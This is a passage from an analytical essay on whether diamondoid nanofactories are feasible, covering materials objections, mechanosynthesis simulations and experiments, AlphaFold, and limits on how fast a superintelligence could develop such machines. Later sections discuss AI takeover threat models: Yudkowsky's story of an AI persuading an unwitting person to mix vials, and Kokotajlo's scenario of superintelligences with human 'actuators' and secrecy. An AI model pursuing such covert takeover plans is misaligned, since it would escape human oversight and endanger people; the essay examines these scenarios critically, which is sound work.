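The pseudonymous blogger bhauth, in *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, made the more damaging criticism that bond energy is a poor predictor of the strength of real materials. Materials usually fail because cracks spread through them. Diamond films 6 millimetres wide and a quarter of a millimetre thick broke at 230 to 410 megapascals, less than a hundredth of the 50 gigapascals in Drexler's list. Spider silk can be stronger than steel for its volume, and the structural parts of wood can be stronger for their weight.

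This argument applies better to large diamond structures than to microscopic machines. By the standard formula for brittle fracture, a material containing a crack of length *a* breaks at a stress of about √(2Eγ/πa), where E is its stiffness and γ is the energy needed to create new surface. With rough values for diamond (a trillion pascals and 5 joules per square metre), a crack of 40 micrometres, which could not fit in a machine one micrometre across, gives about 280 megapascals, in the range of the films. A crack of one nanometre gives about 56 gigapascals, though the formula is only approximate at that scale.

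The chemical objection bhauth raises is harder to answer. Yudkowsky suggested that enzymes able to make diamond might be physically possible, and that they had failed to evolve only because several changes would have to occur at once. According to bhauth, enzymes can't make diamond. Under mild conditions, forming a bond between two carbon atoms depends on neighbouring chemical groups to stabilise the half-finished product, often through a temporary double bond. Inside diamond, each carbon atom is bonded to four others. An atom that already has three fixed bonds to other carbons cannot form the double bond, so adding the fourth takes something far more reactive, such as a radical (a molecule with an unpaired electron), which would also attack the enzyme. A commenter who had thought enzymes might manage it agreed, after this explanation, that it would be very hard. They saw problems with every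 route they could think of, partly because the bulk of the diamond would block most of the space the enzyme needs.

Yudkowsky's scenario starts with proteins and ends with diamond, so this objection applies to the step between them. Drexler's sequence uses sealed machines in its middle stages, rather than enzymes, for this step. Someone would still have to design those machines and build them from softer materials.

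### Energy, feedstock and heat

In 2023, bhauth also published a longer set of objections to the idea of microscopic machines that copy themselves and outperform living things through a fundamentally different mechanism. Most of the objections concern what happens when familiar engineering designs are scaled down.

A microscopic machine can't keep a furnace hot inside itself, because the time an object takes to cool grows with the square of its size. In water, heat takes about 20 hours to spread 10 centimetres and about 7 millionths of a second to spread one micrometre. This rules out melting the machine's material as a 3D printer does, as well as most of the high-temperature chemistry that industry uses to make things that living organisms can't.

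The supply of raw materials limits what a machine could be made of. A shortage of iron often restricts the growth of algae, which need very little of it, so a machine made mostly of metal would run short of material almost at once outside a controlled environment. Small metal parts also corrode quickly. Carbon is plentiful in the air as carbon dioxide, but turning it into diamond takes energy. A cube of diamond one micrometre across holds about 10⁻⁷ joules more than the carbon dioxide it came from. Average sunlight falling on one face would supply that energy in about ten minutes if the machine wasted none of it, or in about 16 hours at 1 percent efficiency. Sunlight alone would therefore allow fairly rapid copying, so the objection depends on how much energy the machine would waste.

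bhauth argues that diamondoid machines would be very wasteful. Parts in a dry interior would stick together, because surface attractions are relatively much stronger at that scale. A vacuum would be worse, since some gas would leak in with every molecule brought from outside, and pumping it out might be impractical or impossible. Cells carry some cargo along tracks, but each step uses fuel, so they mostly let small molecules drift.

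The most general of these objections is that a machine's arms cannot be both rigid enough to hold their position and flexible enough to do the chemistry. Bhauth argues that a catalyst has to change shape to grip a molecule and use the energy of one reaction to drive another, and that anything flexible enough to do this shakes violently at room temperature. Any machine with enough enzymes to supply its arms with energy and materials would already be most of a cell and would not need the arms. Titotal adds a better version of Smalley's sticky fingers problem, which is that a tool holding atoms with covalent bonds has to tear itself away, whereas an enzyme can release its product easily because the attractions between them are weak.

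Flexibility may matter less than bhauth thinks. The organic chemist who corrected titotal noted that chemists already use small, entirely covalent catalysts that do an enzyme's job without large changes of shape. Making these catalysts stiffer can improve them, although some flexibility often helps and they are generally less active than enzymes. Researchers have also simulated rigid tool tips that look nothing like enzymes and would place carbon on diamond. These would need a high vacuum and highly reactive ingredients, and bhauth doubts that a microscopic machine could provide either.

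Other people objected that bhauth considers one change to biology at a time and stops when it creates a new problem, although a designer could make several changes together. For instance, electricity or a turning shaft can carry power through the wall of a vacuum chamber without letting in molecules. Many of bhauth's objections also don't apply to Drexler's nanofactory, because its ingredients, power and cooling come from outside. They are strongest against Yudkowsky's free-living diamondoid bacteria.

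### Whether anything could beat bacteria

Yudkowsky explains the gap between cells and his imagined machines by arguing that evolution makes one small change at a time and so misses designs that need several new parts at once. His example is the freely rotating wheel, which is useless without a bearing. He knew of only three cases in which evolution had produced one. In reply, bhauth listed many more molecules that rotate, including some that unwind or repair DNA. According to bhauth, rotation is uncommon in proteins because back-and-forth motion usually does the same job with a smaller molecule. Cells already have internal tracks, compartments and clusters of enzymes that pass products along, all of which people have proposed as advantages of artificial machines.

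It is risky to assume that a feature cells lack would have helped them but never happened to evolve. But cells evolved to survive and reproduce, and they may be nearly optimal at that without being nearly optimal at anything else. *E. coli* never needed to compute quickly or work in a vacuum. One reply to bhauth suggested using biology for growth and dry machinery for products that biology can't make, even if the machinery copies itself slowly.

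The slogan that biology beats the nanotechnologists is also old. *The Once and Future Nanomachine* (2001), published in the same month as Smalley's article, had the subtitle "Biology outmatches futurists' most elaborate fantasies for molecular robots". This could mean that cells would outperform diamondoid machines, or that nothing could improve on cells, and the evidence for the second claim is much weaker. According to the National Research Council, by 2006 researchers had modified proteins to detect explosives, added a chemical switch to a rotating molecular motor, and enabled cells to use amino acids not found in nature. The committee also pointed out that some proteins work outside the watery conditions Smalley insisted on. The protein that produces oxygen in photosynthesis, for example, operates in an intense electric field at a boundary layer.

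Titotal rejects the second claim, arguing that evolution works under constraints a designer can ignore, so a designer should be able to do better given enough time. Even bhauth, who is much more impressed by evolution, claims to have designed a more efficient way of capturing carbon dioxide than the natural ones. But Titotal advises anyone in a hurry to start from DNA and proteins, which have been tested for more than three billion years, rather than from diamond, where attempts to build such machines have stalled.

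A machine could also be dangerous without being better than a bacterium. Mirror life, meaning hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, would have no stronger materials or better source of energy than ordinary life, but immune systems might struggle to recognise it. When a commenter raised it as a possible counterexample, bhauth was not very worried about mirror life but considered artificial pathogens in general a major concern.

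## What attempts to build with single atoms have achieved

Building a diamondoid machine requires a tool that can carry an atom to a chosen spot, bond it there, let go, and then add another on top. Physicists have moved single atoms since 1990, but until very recently they could do little more than rearrange the surface of a crystal.

### Rearranging a surface

Most of this work relies on the scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp tip about a nanometre above a surface and applies a voltage. A tiny current crosses the gap and falls steeply as the gap widens, so the microscope can map the surface atom by atom. The tip can also drag atoms across the surface. In 1990, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM spelled out the company's initials with 35 xenon atoms on nickel. Xenon hardly bonds to anything, which made the atoms easy to slide but useless as a building material.

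Silicon is a harder test because strong covalent bonds hold its atoms in place. In 2003, Oyabu and colleagues used an atomic force microscope, which measures the force on its tip instead of a current. They pressed the tip gently into a silicon surface, removed a chosen atom, and put an atom into a gap they had made, using only mechanical force.

The method with the most practical use so far starts with silicon covered by a single layer of hydrogen. Electrons from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope knock off chosen hydrogen atoms, and gas molecules then react with the bare spots. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) notes that other groups have used this method to make single-atom transistors and experimental quantum devices. But the gas molecules arrive in random orientations, so researchers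 have placed only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic, with atomic precision.

### The plan to go straight to diamond

Freitas and Merkle's Nanofactory Collaboration wanted to build three-dimensional structures out of diamond. It planned to have diamond mechanosynthesis, automatic assembly and mass parallel production working by 2023, and nanofactories on sale by 2030.

This plan skipped the soft, protein-based machines at the start of Drexler's sequence. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?*, the timetable also assumed ideal funding of $1 million to $5 million a year. Participants contributed time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year up to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010. Lack of money probably explains part of the delay. But forecasts made without this condition were also much too early. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that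 molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

Simulations cost less than experiments, and by September 2007 the Collaboration had used them to analyse 65 reaction sequences for making diamond, graphene and the tools themselves, including the reactions that would reload each tool after use. *A Minimal Toolset for Positional Diamond Mechanosynthesis* (2008) describes nine tools. The three main ones would remove a hydrogen atom, add a hydrogen atom, and place a pair of carbon atoms. This was a much more specific answer to Smalley's questions about chemistry than Drexler had given, though every reaction in it was simulated.

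### Placing two carbon atoms in a simulation

The tool for placing carbon received the most study. Merkle and Freitas first analysed it in 2003 in *Theoretical Analysis of a Carbon-Carbon Dimer Placement Tool for Diamond Mechanosynthesis*. Its tip is a small cluster of diamond-like cages with germanium or silicon atoms at two corners, which hold a pair of carbon atoms called a dimer. Germanium and silicon were meant to make the dimer easier to detach.

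Mann and colleagues then calculated what would happen when such a tool met a bare diamond surface. They used density functional theory, which approximates the energy of a group of atoms from the arrangement of its electrons. Chemists and physicists often give such energies in electronvolts (eV). One eV is the energy an electron gains in crossing a potential difference of one volt, and one eV per bond is about 96 kilojoules per mole. A carbon-carbon bond takes about 3.6 eV to break, while the typical thermal energy at room temperature is 0.026 eV.

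When the tool presses the dimer against the diamond, the dimer bonds to the surface while still attached to the tool. This step should happen readily, because it lowers the energy by about 3 eV. Pulling the tool away and leaving the dimer behind then takes about 5 eV. At 5 eV for every pair of carbon atoms, a kilogram of diamond would require only about 20 megajoules, or less than 6 kilowatt-hours. The problem is that the tool can also come free by taking the dimer with it, which reverses the first step and takes only about 3 eV.

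Mann and colleagues also simulated the motion of the atoms as the tool withdrew. The germanium tool left the dimer on the surface in one run out of five, and the silicon tool never did. They estimated the extra barrier to leaving the dimer behind at about 1 eV, and argued that the simulated atoms, with 17 eV of internal energy in total, could sometimes overcome it.

Titotal, who worked through the paper in 2023, would have liked more explanation of this point. At room temperature, each atom has less than a tenth of an electronvolt of thermal energy, so 17 eV is roughly the thermal energy of 220 atoms. The chance of heat concentrating an extra electronvolt in the right bond is about one in 10¹⁷ per vibration, far too small to explain one success in five. Presumably the pull of the tool explains it. If so, the result depends on exactly how the tool moves as well as on the energies before and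 after.

The calculation also showed that the dimers of two loaded tools could fuse if the tools touched, ruining both, and that a loaded tool could tear a hydrogen atom off a neighbour, leaving its own carbon unreactive. A factory with millions of tools would have to keep them apart.

*Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006), a later simulation, was more encouraging. It followed the atoms in more detail and found that the germanium tool worked at temperatures up to 300 kelvin, about room temperature. The silicon tool worked at 80 kelvin but not controllably at 300. The germanium tool also placed a second dimer one space away from the first and fitted a third between them. According to the Foresight Institute's *diamond mechanosynthesis modeled on 200 atom surface*, the computing took more than 100,000 processor-hours, or over eleven years on a single processor.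 Titotal found it odd that the dimer ended up in the less favourable place every time, but did not claim to know enough about simulations of pulling to call the result wrong.

The 2006 simulations also suggest how accurately the tool would have to move. The third dimer could be no more than 0.03 nanometres off target in the direction with the tighter tolerance. By the formula for thermal vibration given earlier, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre at room temperature almost never strays by 0.1 nanometres, but it strays by more than 0.03 nanometres about one time in seven. At 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, heat would move the arm by only about 0.002 nanometres, which helps explain why experimenters prefer to work in the cold.

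*Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, a patent on the tool, includes Mann and colleagues' study as a worked example, although nobody had made the tool.

### Ten months on diamond

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, was one of the few experimenters to criticise the proposal in detail. In a 2004 debate with a supporter of molecular nanotechnology, he called even Mann and colleagues' single reaction "practically near-impossible". He asked how anyone would find one molecular tool with another to prepare it for use. He also said he had lost count of the experiments in his laboratory that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip instead of sliding across the surface.

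Moriarty had separate objections to one of the two ways Freitas proposed to make the tool. The Kurzweil Library's *How To Make a Nanodiamond* describes the two men working through these objections point by point in friendly correspondence. Moriarty eventually agreed to try the experiments himself, and his was the only experimental group in the Nanofactory Collaboration. The Collaboration reported the funding as $3 million over five years from October 2008.

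Moriarty later told titotal that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poorly resolved images. One difficulty was that a good diamond surface takes much more work to prepare than a silicon one. An experimenter prepares silicon by passing a current through it, heating it to about 1,200 degrees Celsius and letting it cool, which reliably produces large flat terraces.

The other difficulty was that tips constantly lose their sharp ends. On silicon, a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface usually repairs the damage by coating the tip in silicon. Diamond is too hard for this, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back.

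Other researchers had already imaged diamond with tunnelling microscopes, but the Nottingham group wanted to drive reactions by force, which required an atomic force microscope. In 2010, another laboratory produced the first atomic force microscope images to show single atoms on diamond. Without images like these, an experimenter who placed a dimer could not tell that it had worked.

The group switched to silicon after about a year and did much better, making an atomic-scale switch that the tip could flip by mechanical force. It never tested the germanium tool, so its experience doesn't settle whether the simulated reaction works, but does show that a practical problem missing from the calculations can stop a project at the first step.

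### Titotal's estimate

Titotal reviewed this history in 2023 and found hardly any published work on diamond mechanosynthesis after 2013. The field looked fairly dead. Titotal thought the researchers had made a reasonable attempt at a very hard problem and that someone might revive the field, but guessed that at the rate of research at the time, nanofactories were at least sixty years away, if they ever came.

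Titotal also put the chance that a self-copying diamondoid nanofactory could ever exist at between zero and 10 percent. A single unworkable step would rule it out, and the simulations had already found several steps that might not work. Titotal put the chance above 95 percent for something self-copying and more impressive than a bacterium if it could be made of any material. A commenter who disagreed put the chance for diamondoid at about 80 percent. There were no experiments on diamond to go by, so the two diamondoid estimates mostly reflected how much each person trusted the theory.

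### Carbon on silicon

The revival came from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that wants to sell atomically precise manufacturing. The Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government have funded its research, and Freitas and Merkle have co-authored its papers.

Experimenters can't see how the atoms at the end of an ordinary tunnelling microscope's tip are arranged, so when they try to use the tip as a chemical tool, they don't know the structure of one of the two reactants. Barrera and colleagues got around this by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Their probe ends in a clean, flat terrace of silicon tens of nanometres across. Below it, tall molecules stand well apart on a second piece of silicon. When the probe passes over a molecule, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and produces an image of the probe. The same molecule can then be used as a tool on the probe. For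 silicon, this answers Moriarty's question about finding one tool with another, because each molecule shows up as a separate image.

The body of each molecule is an adamantane cage, a small diamondoid from ordinary chemistry, with a germanium atom in one corner. Three legs attach it to the silicon below, and two carbon atoms stick up from the germanium under a protective cap of iodine. The experimenter removes the iodine with a voltage, exposing a highly reactive carbon atom, and lines that atom up with the target. The experimenter then sets the voltage to zero so that only mechanical force acts, and moves the probe in and back out, 0.05 nanometres deeper each time, taking a new image after each attempt until something changes. A different molecule is then used to image the result.

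Barrera and colleagues used this method to remove single hydrogen atoms. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried to place carbon dimers on bare silicon, and the dimer stayed on the surface in 107 of 197 trials. The tool's carbon first bonds to a silicon atom, and then the tool and surface separate. If the germanium-carbon bond in the tool breaks, which takes about 5.2 eV, the dimer stays behind. But only three bonds of 2.2 to 2.6 eV hold the silicon atom in the surface, and if these break one after another, the silicon atom comes out instead.

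They then replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which raised the strength of the tool's bond from about 5.2 to 5.5 eV, and they shortened the legs. In 63 trials at 4 kelvin and 100 at 77 kelvin, the new tool never released its dimer and pulled out a silicon atom every time. They used it to cut an L-shaped pit about ten atoms in size and, in another case, to remove a stray atom left by an earlier step.

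Cowie, Deimert and colleagues had more success placing carbon because they prepared the surface first (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). They covered the probe in hydrogen, then used voltage pulses to remove just two hydrogen atoms, one on either side of a groove. A dimer that arrived there bonded to one bare silicon atom and then tipped over to bond with the other, since there was almost nothing else nearby for it to react with. They made an X from nine dimers (18 carbon atoms) this way. They also added a second dimer to one already in place, producing a chain of four carbon atoms.

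| Operation | Successes | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a dimer on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |
| Place a dimer on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second dimer beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | Cowie and colleagues |
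| Extend one dimer to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the other dimer to four carbons | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |

The most common identifiable mistake, in 9 of the 351 trials by Cowie and colleagues, was that the reactive carbon took a hydrogen atom from a neighbouring site. In older simulations, Mann and colleagues had predicted the same kind of mistake between tools. Bond energies, however, were a poor guide to where the dimer would end up. Calculations for the prepared surface gave 5.20 eV for the germanium-carbon bond and 5.14 eV for the silicon-carbon bond, which slightly favours the dimer leaving with the tool, but it nearly always stayed on the surface. Titotal's suspicion of the 2006 result rested on a comparison of energies, so it is weaker than it looked in 2023.

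The new results warrant caution. They come from preprints by a company with patents on the method, and Blue and colleagues say that their underlying data are not public because they form part of the company's intellectual property. The researchers also identify each product indirectly, by comparing microscope images with simulated ones, and the images can't show exactly what kind of bond joins two carbon atoms. For the four-carbon chain, the simulated image has a feature that the real one lacks, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution. Still, they have several independent reasons for their interpretation, and the same features appeared dozens of times.

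### How far this is from a machine

In 2023, titotal wrote, fairly at the time, that even depositing one dimer on a surface had proved too hard. If the CBN results hold up, this is no longer true of silicon. The sixty-year estimate assumed that research would continue at its 2023 rate, when almost nobody was working on the problem, but one of the CBN papers has 58 authors. It would be reasonable to put less weight on the estimate now, but so much work remains that the new results don't support any particular shorter one.

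Drexler's minimal assembler would contain about 20 million atoms, roughly a million times as many as the X. Errors are a bigger obstacle than size. Multiplying the four success rates for the pair of four-carbon chains gives about a 70 percent chance of completing both without a mistake. At a 93 percent success rate per step, a structure of 100 dimers would be built without an error about once in a thousand attempts. Even 163 successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 percent, whereas Drexler's assembler could tolerate one error in 100 million operations.

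These figures would matter less if the machine could find and fix its own mistakes, as Blue and colleagues did with their stray silicon atom. But finding a mistake currently requires taking a new image, and Drexler's devices would perform a million operations a second. CBN's tools can also be used only once each. The Collaboration's plans include reactions to reload a spent tool, whereas the experimenters move on to a fresh molecule.

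In a chain of carbon atoms, each atom bonds to two neighbours, whereas in diamond it bonds to four. The silicon experiments have not yet attempted to add the fourth bond, the step that bhauth thought enzymes could not perform. All of the experiments took place in an ultra-high vacuum at 77 kelvin or below, inside a conventionally built instrument that is enormous compared with its product.

### Machines made of DNA and protein

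Work on soft molecular machines has gone much further. Researchers can fold DNA into cubes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to attack tumours in mice. Chemists in Britain made a molecular arm that responds to changes in acidity by picking up a cargo molecule on one side and setting it down on the other. Protein design has also advanced, and David Baker received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

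This is encouraging for those who, like Drexler and Yudkowsky, expect the route to nanofactories to begin with proteins. It shows that research on the first stage is productive, but it doesn't yet help with the later stages. Titotal asked why a tool should work better when held by a wobbly biological machine than by a computer-controlled probe, and the CBN experiments make that question harder to answer. Their reactive carbon would not survive in the water that proteins work in, and the steadiness they need comes partly from a temperature at which water is frozen. No laboratory has demonstrated the intermediate machines that Drexler's sequence places between proteins and nanofactories.

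### What would count as progress

In 2023, Moriarty told titotal that nobody had used a scanning probe to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. The four-carbon chain and the L-shaped pit are steps toward this, but neither is a solid object with one layer of atoms on top of another.

A more convincing result would be a block of carbon several layers thick, whose inner atoms each have four bonds. The smallest worthwhile target might be a single ten-carbon adamantane cage. Chemists already make adamantane in bulk, so the cage itself would not be a useful product, but building it piece by piece would require the branching bonds that the chains lack. The laboratory would need to build the same structure dozens of times from the same instructions, and a second laboratory with no stake in the patents would need to repeat the work. The important test after that would be to build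 a working tool tip by the same method and use it to place the next atom.

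## Whether thinking can replace experiments

CBN's researchers learned to place carbon on silicon through hundreds of trials with specialised equipment. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to do something far harder, quickly and with few failed attempts, which assumes that faster thinking would produce faster results. Rapid takeoff requires a similar assumption, because AI researchers also learn from experiments, although they run theirs on computer chips.

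### How much a few observations reveal

The best-known argument that a superintelligence would need very little data is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and each change carries one bit of information. After about six weeks, some four million bits have arrived, forming a single picture. A new picture follows every ten years, and physicists and cryptographers use the time between them to work out that the pictures show objects in a five-dimensional space. The second picture rules out a rival theory, the third requires a correction, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

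The senders turn out to be rather stupid, and so slow that half a billion human years pass in three of their days. In that time, humanity gets onto the senders' internet, reads their physics papers, solves their version of protein folding, and persuades one of them to mix the contents of vials that arrive in the mail. The mixture produces the first of three generations of molecular machines. Yudkowsky intends humanity to represent an AI and the senders to represent us.

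He concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

In a 2023 reply, titotal agreed that an AI could learn a great deal from the first few frames. It could infer that objects exist in three dimensions and, soon afterwards, that the apple accelerates at a constant rate. The summary of the story in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* claims only about this much. But under Newton's law all masses attract each other, and a video of falling apples contains almost no sign of that. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than three trillionths of a newton, which would move each of them by about a nanometre in ten seconds. (Titotal's figure is roughly a tenth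 of this, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, but the conclusion is the same.) A gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and a cage to keep out draughts to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory.

Titotal had also illustrated the reply with pictures of an apple and of grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer-generated. Neither of the programs that made them contained Newton's law of gravity, so no amount of intelligence could have found it in the pictures.

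Yudkowsky allows for this objection in his story. He writes that an observation gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and that his point is how far people are from the theoretical limit. Titotal accepts that no real AI would be restricted to a few frames. An AI with internet access can look up general relativity. Even in the story, humanity learns a lot from experiments that the senders have already done. But to design a molecular machine, an AI would need to know how particular atoms behave on a particular surface. If nobody has studied this, the AI would have to calculate the answer or arrange an experiment.

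### What simulation costs

Since 1926, physicists have known the equation that governs the electrons in a molecule. It is hard to solve because each electron affects all the others. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom together have 28 electrons, and describing their joint state on a grid with only ten points in each direction would take 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

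Chemists therefore use approximations, and the more accurate ones cost more. For density functional theory, the method Mann and colleagues used on diamond, the cost usually grows with about the cube of the number of atoms. For CCSD(T), which many chemists treat as the standard of accuracy for small molecules, it grows with about the seventh power. If each method took a minute for ten atoms, larger systems would take this long on the same computer:

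| Atoms | Cost grows with the cube | Cost grows with the seventh power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 100 | 17 hours | 19 years |
| 1,000 | 1.9 years | 190 million years |

A million times more computing power would let the faster method handle 100 times as many atoms, but the more accurate one only about seven times as many.

These figures make simulation look less useful than it is. Atoms mostly respond to their near neighbours, so newer versions of both methods greatly reduce the computation by simplifying interactions at a distance. Machine-learning models trained on quantum calculations can approximate their results in computing time that grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. An AI might well find better shortcuts. It also wouldn't need to simulate all 20 million atoms of Drexler's assembler at once, just as an engineer doesn't need to simulate every atom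 in a bridge. It could study one reaction at a time and choose designs whose behaviour is easy to predict.

But a model that imitates an approximate method also reproduces its errors, and someone has to check the results against reality. For example, calculated bond energies failed to predict where CBN's dimers would end up. A fuller simulation of the motion might have predicted this correctly, but nobody could be sure without running the experiment.

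A simulation also leaves out anything its designer doesn't know about. A calculation for a perfect diamond surface won't reveal the impurities in a real diamond or the current shape of the microscope's tip, and worn tips caused much of the Nottingham group's trouble. Titotal (2023), in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, gives the example of a labmate who has been accidentally contaminating the samples. A clever enough AI might suspect the labmate sooner than a person would, but it would still need a clean sample to find out whether it was right.

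### What AlphaFold solved

Both sides cite protein structure prediction. Researchers had tried for more than fifty years to predict a protein's folded shape from its sequence of amino acids. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network, built at the AI company DeepMind, that usually succeeds. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that laboratories had recently determined but not yet made public, AlphaFold's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.096 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 0.28 nanometres for the next best entry.

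Yudkowsky recalls in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could solve protein folding without planet-sized computers, and says this question has become less common since AlphaFold. He is right about those critics, who assumed that the only way to find a protein's shape was to simulate the physics. Jumper and colleagues say such simulation had proved very difficult even for moderate-sized proteins, and AlphaFold avoided most of it.

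AlphaFold could predict protein structures because laboratories had already determined many of them by experiment. *Structural biology* puts its training data at more than 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimental results. According to Jumper and colleagues, laboratories had determined the structures of around 100,000 different proteins, and a single structure could take months to years. At six months each, that would be 50,000 years of work. AlphaFold also compares each protein with its relatives in other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so related sequences help AlphaFold infer which parts lie close together. Because these sequences record which variants survived over millions of years, they are also a kind of experimental data.

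Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that decades of experiments had determined the structure of only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold's public database later grew to about 200 million predicted structures, more than a thousand for every structure in the training data, though some predictions are much more reliable than others.

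AlphaFold therefore supports the claim that once laboratories have collected enough examples of one kind, an AI can replace a huge number of further experiments of that kind. This is a more limited claim than either side tends to make. Nobody has collected enough examples for diamondoid machinery. CBN has published only a few hundred trials of its tools, all on silicon.

The archive has gaps even for proteins. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Enzymes* explains that enzymes often change shape dramatically as they work, but the structures used to train design software are overwhelmingly from crystals and other "frozen" images. This has made enzymes exceptionally difficult to design by computer. The proteins in Yudkowsky's first nanofactory would presumably have to move too.

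### A time budget

Suppose an AI makes all the thinking in a project 50 times faster but leaves the laboratory work as it was. If laboratory work used to take up a fraction *f* of the time, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (f + (1 − f)/50)

The last column below applies this to a project that would otherwise take sixty years, titotal's minimum estimate for nanofactories at the 2023 rate of research.

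| Share of time in the laboratory | Overall speed-up | Speed-up if thinking took no time | A sixty-year project would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 54 years |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times | 31 years |
| 10% | 8.5 times | 10 times | 7 years |
| 1% | 34 times | 100 times | 1.8 years |

If half the project is laboratory time, making the AI cleverer soon stops helping. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the speed.

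This calculation is weak because it treats laboratory time as fixed. Laboratory time is roughly the number of rounds of experiments times the length of each round, and a better thinker could reduce both. It could choose more informative experiments, run many at once, and skip any whose result it could predict. If half the project is laboratory time, and the AI also cuts that time to a fifth, the project goes about nine times as fast instead of twice as fast. *That Alien Message* argues, in effect, that the number of rounds could fall almost to zero.

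Some rounds of experiments have a minimum length, because bacteria have to grow and vacuum chambers have to pump down. But a lot of laboratory time is delay. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the AI model Claude analysed measurements of a chemical sample in under 25 minutes, while the laboratory's finished report came four days after the first measurement. A chemist needs only 30 to 60 minutes to do this analysis by hand, so Claude was at most about twice as fast, and most of the four days went on something else, such as further tests or waiting. An AI that managed the whole laboratory could probably remove much of this delay without speeding up any of the chemistry.

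### Kokotajlo and titotal

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected in 2023 that titotal had focused on the wrong scenario. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could develop nanofactories within a few years. If that took ten years, he thought, they would probably have better ways of taking over the world.

Kokotajlo, a commenter, put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible at about 80 percent, while titotal put it at 0 to 10 percent. The two largely agreed on the chance that a nanofactory made of any material is possible. Kokotajlo guessed, "wildly", that there was about a 50 percent chance of some very powerful nanofactory appearing, but only about a 5 percent chance that it would be made of diamondoid. He expected diamondoid to take far more research than a material that is merely good enough, even if diamondoid is the best in theory.

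He chose 50 percent because little is known about how much research the task would require. It might take ten times as much insight, computing and experiment as humanity has put in so far, or a billion times as much. He thought a million superintelligences had a fair chance because they could do enough research to succeed across much of that range. He admitted that he had more or less made the number up, and said titotal seemed to have done the same.

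Titotal thought that even a million cooperating superintelligences would probably fail, because experiments would slow them down. If they employed people in a laboratory, the work would go at human speed. To do without people, they would first need a specialised automated laboratory, which people would have to build, probably over more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that the people would only be "actuators", carrying out instructions, so the work need not go at a human pace. He thought superintelligences with an obedient nation to help them might get an automated laboratory in less than a year, or a couple of years at most. Titotal asked whether somebody in that nation wouldn't warn the rest of the world.

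Kokotajlo has the stronger argument about human helpers. A technician who follows good instructions all day gets much more done than one who spends most of the week working out what went wrong. But Titotal's point about secrecy matters more for Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the AI has only one unwitting helper and a beaker. Kokotajlo said his AIs would not be working covertly, and that secrecy would probably make the job significantly harder. His 50 percent estimate therefore doesn't apply to Yudkowsky's plan, to which he would presumably give a lower probability.

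### Evidence from laboratories

In 2023, all of this was speculation about future systems. Some evidence now comes from AI working with real laboratories, mostly on proteins and DNA.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports a test in which Claude designed proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets, with little human help after the first prompt. Outside companies made and tested the proteins. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* gives success rates of 26.7 and 22.6 percent for two versions of Claude working on all the targets in one session, and 35.1 percent when each target had its own session. The typical success rate is 10 to 15 percent. Some of the targets came from design contests, and in four of the six contests Claude had access to the human entries, though it had instructions not to use them.

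At a success rate of 25 percent, ten independent designs have about a 94 percent chance of including one that works, so one round of testing may replace several. But the rate varied from 90 percent for one target to zero for another, so trying more designs doesn't always help. A machine also needs all of its parts to work together. If it had ten new parts and each had a 35 percent chance of working, the first attempt would have about a 1 in 36,000 chance of success. For an even chance, each part would need a success rate of about 93 percent.

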